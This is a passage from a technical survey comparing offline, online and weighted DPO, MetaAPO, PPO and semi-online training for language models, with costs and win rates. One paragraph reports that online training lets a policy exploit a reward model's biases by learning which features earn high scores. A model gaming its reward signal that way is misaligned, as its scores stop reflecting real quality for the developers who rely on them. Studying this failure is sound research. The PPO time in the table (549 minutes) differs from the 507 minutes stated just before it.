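Going further and sampling every rejected response from the current policy may add little. In theory, DPO then nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Early in training, the σ factor is close to 0.5 for every pair, so the push on freshly sampled rejected responses averages out to about zero. What remains is, for small β,

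∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇[−E[log π_θ(y_w|x)] + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)],

which is the gradient of the supervised loss with a KL penalty added. Pan and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback prompts with their best chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%, online DPO with fresh rejected responses 37.6%, and ordinary DPO with the worst stored responses as the rejected ones 36.5%. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the order was different, with 18.7%, 19.0% and 20.9%.

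The derivation also suggests that weighting the rejected response can reduce the average push that stored rejected responses give the model. An exact ratio weight would cancel this push at first order, while a likelihood weight only reduces the part that comes from responses the model rarely writes.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, let a learned weight decide where new samples are worth their cost. Their method, MetaAPO, computes ℓ_off = log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)) for each stored pair, which is high if the policy already ranks the pair correctly. A small neural network turns this score into a weight w between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − w, the current policy generates several new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks a new pair from them. The policy then trains on both pairs with the loss

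L = −E[w · ℓ_off + (1 − w) · ℓ_on],

where ℓ_on is the same score for the new pair. The developers update the weighting network periodically during training.

MetaAPO's weight, unlike WPO's, depends on the margin and not on likelihood. A pair of responses that the policy would never write still gets a high weight if the policy ranks it correctly. In the published algorithm, however, a stored pair enters training only if its prompt receives new samples. If w is 0.9, the prompt receives them 10% of the time, so the stored pair has an average influence of 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 and the new pair 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If w is 0.1, the averages are 0.09 for the stored pair and 0.81 for the new one. Where the policy already handles the stored pair well, both pairs therefore have little influence, and part of MetaAPO's benefit may come from concentrating on difficult prompts.

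Yang and colleagues report that MetaAPO beat offline and online methods on AlpacaEval 2 and two other benchmarks, while using 42% fewer new annotations than online DPO. This suggests that many new samples are redundant, but it doesn't show that weights can replace the rest.

Fresh samples can also give worse results than older samples from the same model. *CroCo* (2026) tuned a model on its own generations in several languages, using a separate reward model to label them. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline score by step 200 and stayed there. Online DPO, which drew 16 new responses per prompt, remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. According to the paper, online training lets the policy exploit the reward model's biases, because it keeps learning which features earn high scores. With offline data, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses once.

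The paper also cites Pan and colleagues' result that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning, but that result assumes fixed chosen responses, which ordinary online DPO doesn't have. Offline training also doesn't always do better when the reward model is external. Kim and colleagues used an external reward model in both of their experiments, and their on-policy models did better. The reward model's accuracy on new responses probably matters more than whether it is external.

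### What each approach costs

WPO and IS-DPO need no new responses or labels and almost no extra computation. Hybrid data is much more expensive. Zhou and colleagues' recipe requires about 315,000 samples from the model, 63,000 responses from GPT-4 Turbo and 378,000 GPT-4 Turbo scores for the roughly 63,000 UltraFeedback prompts. But most of this is a single batch job before training begins, and developers can reuse the scored GPT-4 Turbo responses for other models.

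Sampling during training is slower because the model has to generate each response token by token. Ackermann and colleagues timed their Pythia 1B summarization runs on eight A100 GPUs. Training the reward model took 42 minutes, and running PPO for 300,000 samples took 507 minutes. They give no time for DPO or WPO. Assuming the reward model made one pass over its 278,000 pairs, and that DPO and WPO each take the same work per pair plus a pass through the reference policy, training with either on 100,000 pairs would take about 20 minutes. The times below exclude producing and labeling the initial pairs, which all the methods share.

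| Method | Training time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 20 minutes (estimate) | 43.7% |
| WPO | about 20 minutes (estimate) | 47.0% |
| PPO | 549 minutes | 62.9% |
| OCRM, one refit | 432 minutes | 71.4% |
| OCRM, two refits | 653 minutes | 73.6% |

WPO therefore gained its 3.3 points with almost no extra training time, while PPO took more than 25 times as long to gain 19.2 points over DPO. Longer training would not have closed the gap, because it made both DPO and WPO worse. OCRM with one refit was faster than PPO because it needed only 200,000 samples. Each refit took 52 minutes, including 10 to compute the weights. On the larger Pythia models, though, PPO and GRPO had lower win rates than DPO despite using more compute.

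A reward model can label a new response in a fraction of a second, but it may be wrong about responses unlike those it trained on. Human annotators avoid that problem, but training has to wait for them in every round. Before committing to either, a developer could run the comparison that Sun and colleagues propose. With 500 prompts, it takes 1,000 new responses and 2,000 automatic judgements. The resulting share has a standard error of at most about two percentage points, which would be small enough to distinguish Zephyr's 40% from an even split.

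Sampling also doesn't have to use the latest parameters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes semi-online DPO, in which a separate copy of the model generates the responses and is updated only every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and gets closer to offline as s increases. With a larger s, generation and training can run in parallel, but the samples are slightly outdated.

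Ratio weights suit this arrangement better than they suit UltraFeedback. The developer knows the probability of every response under the model that generated it. That model is only a few updates behind the current policy, so the weights vary less and the samples cover most of what the current policy would generate. None of the comparisons above tested weighted DPO in this setting.
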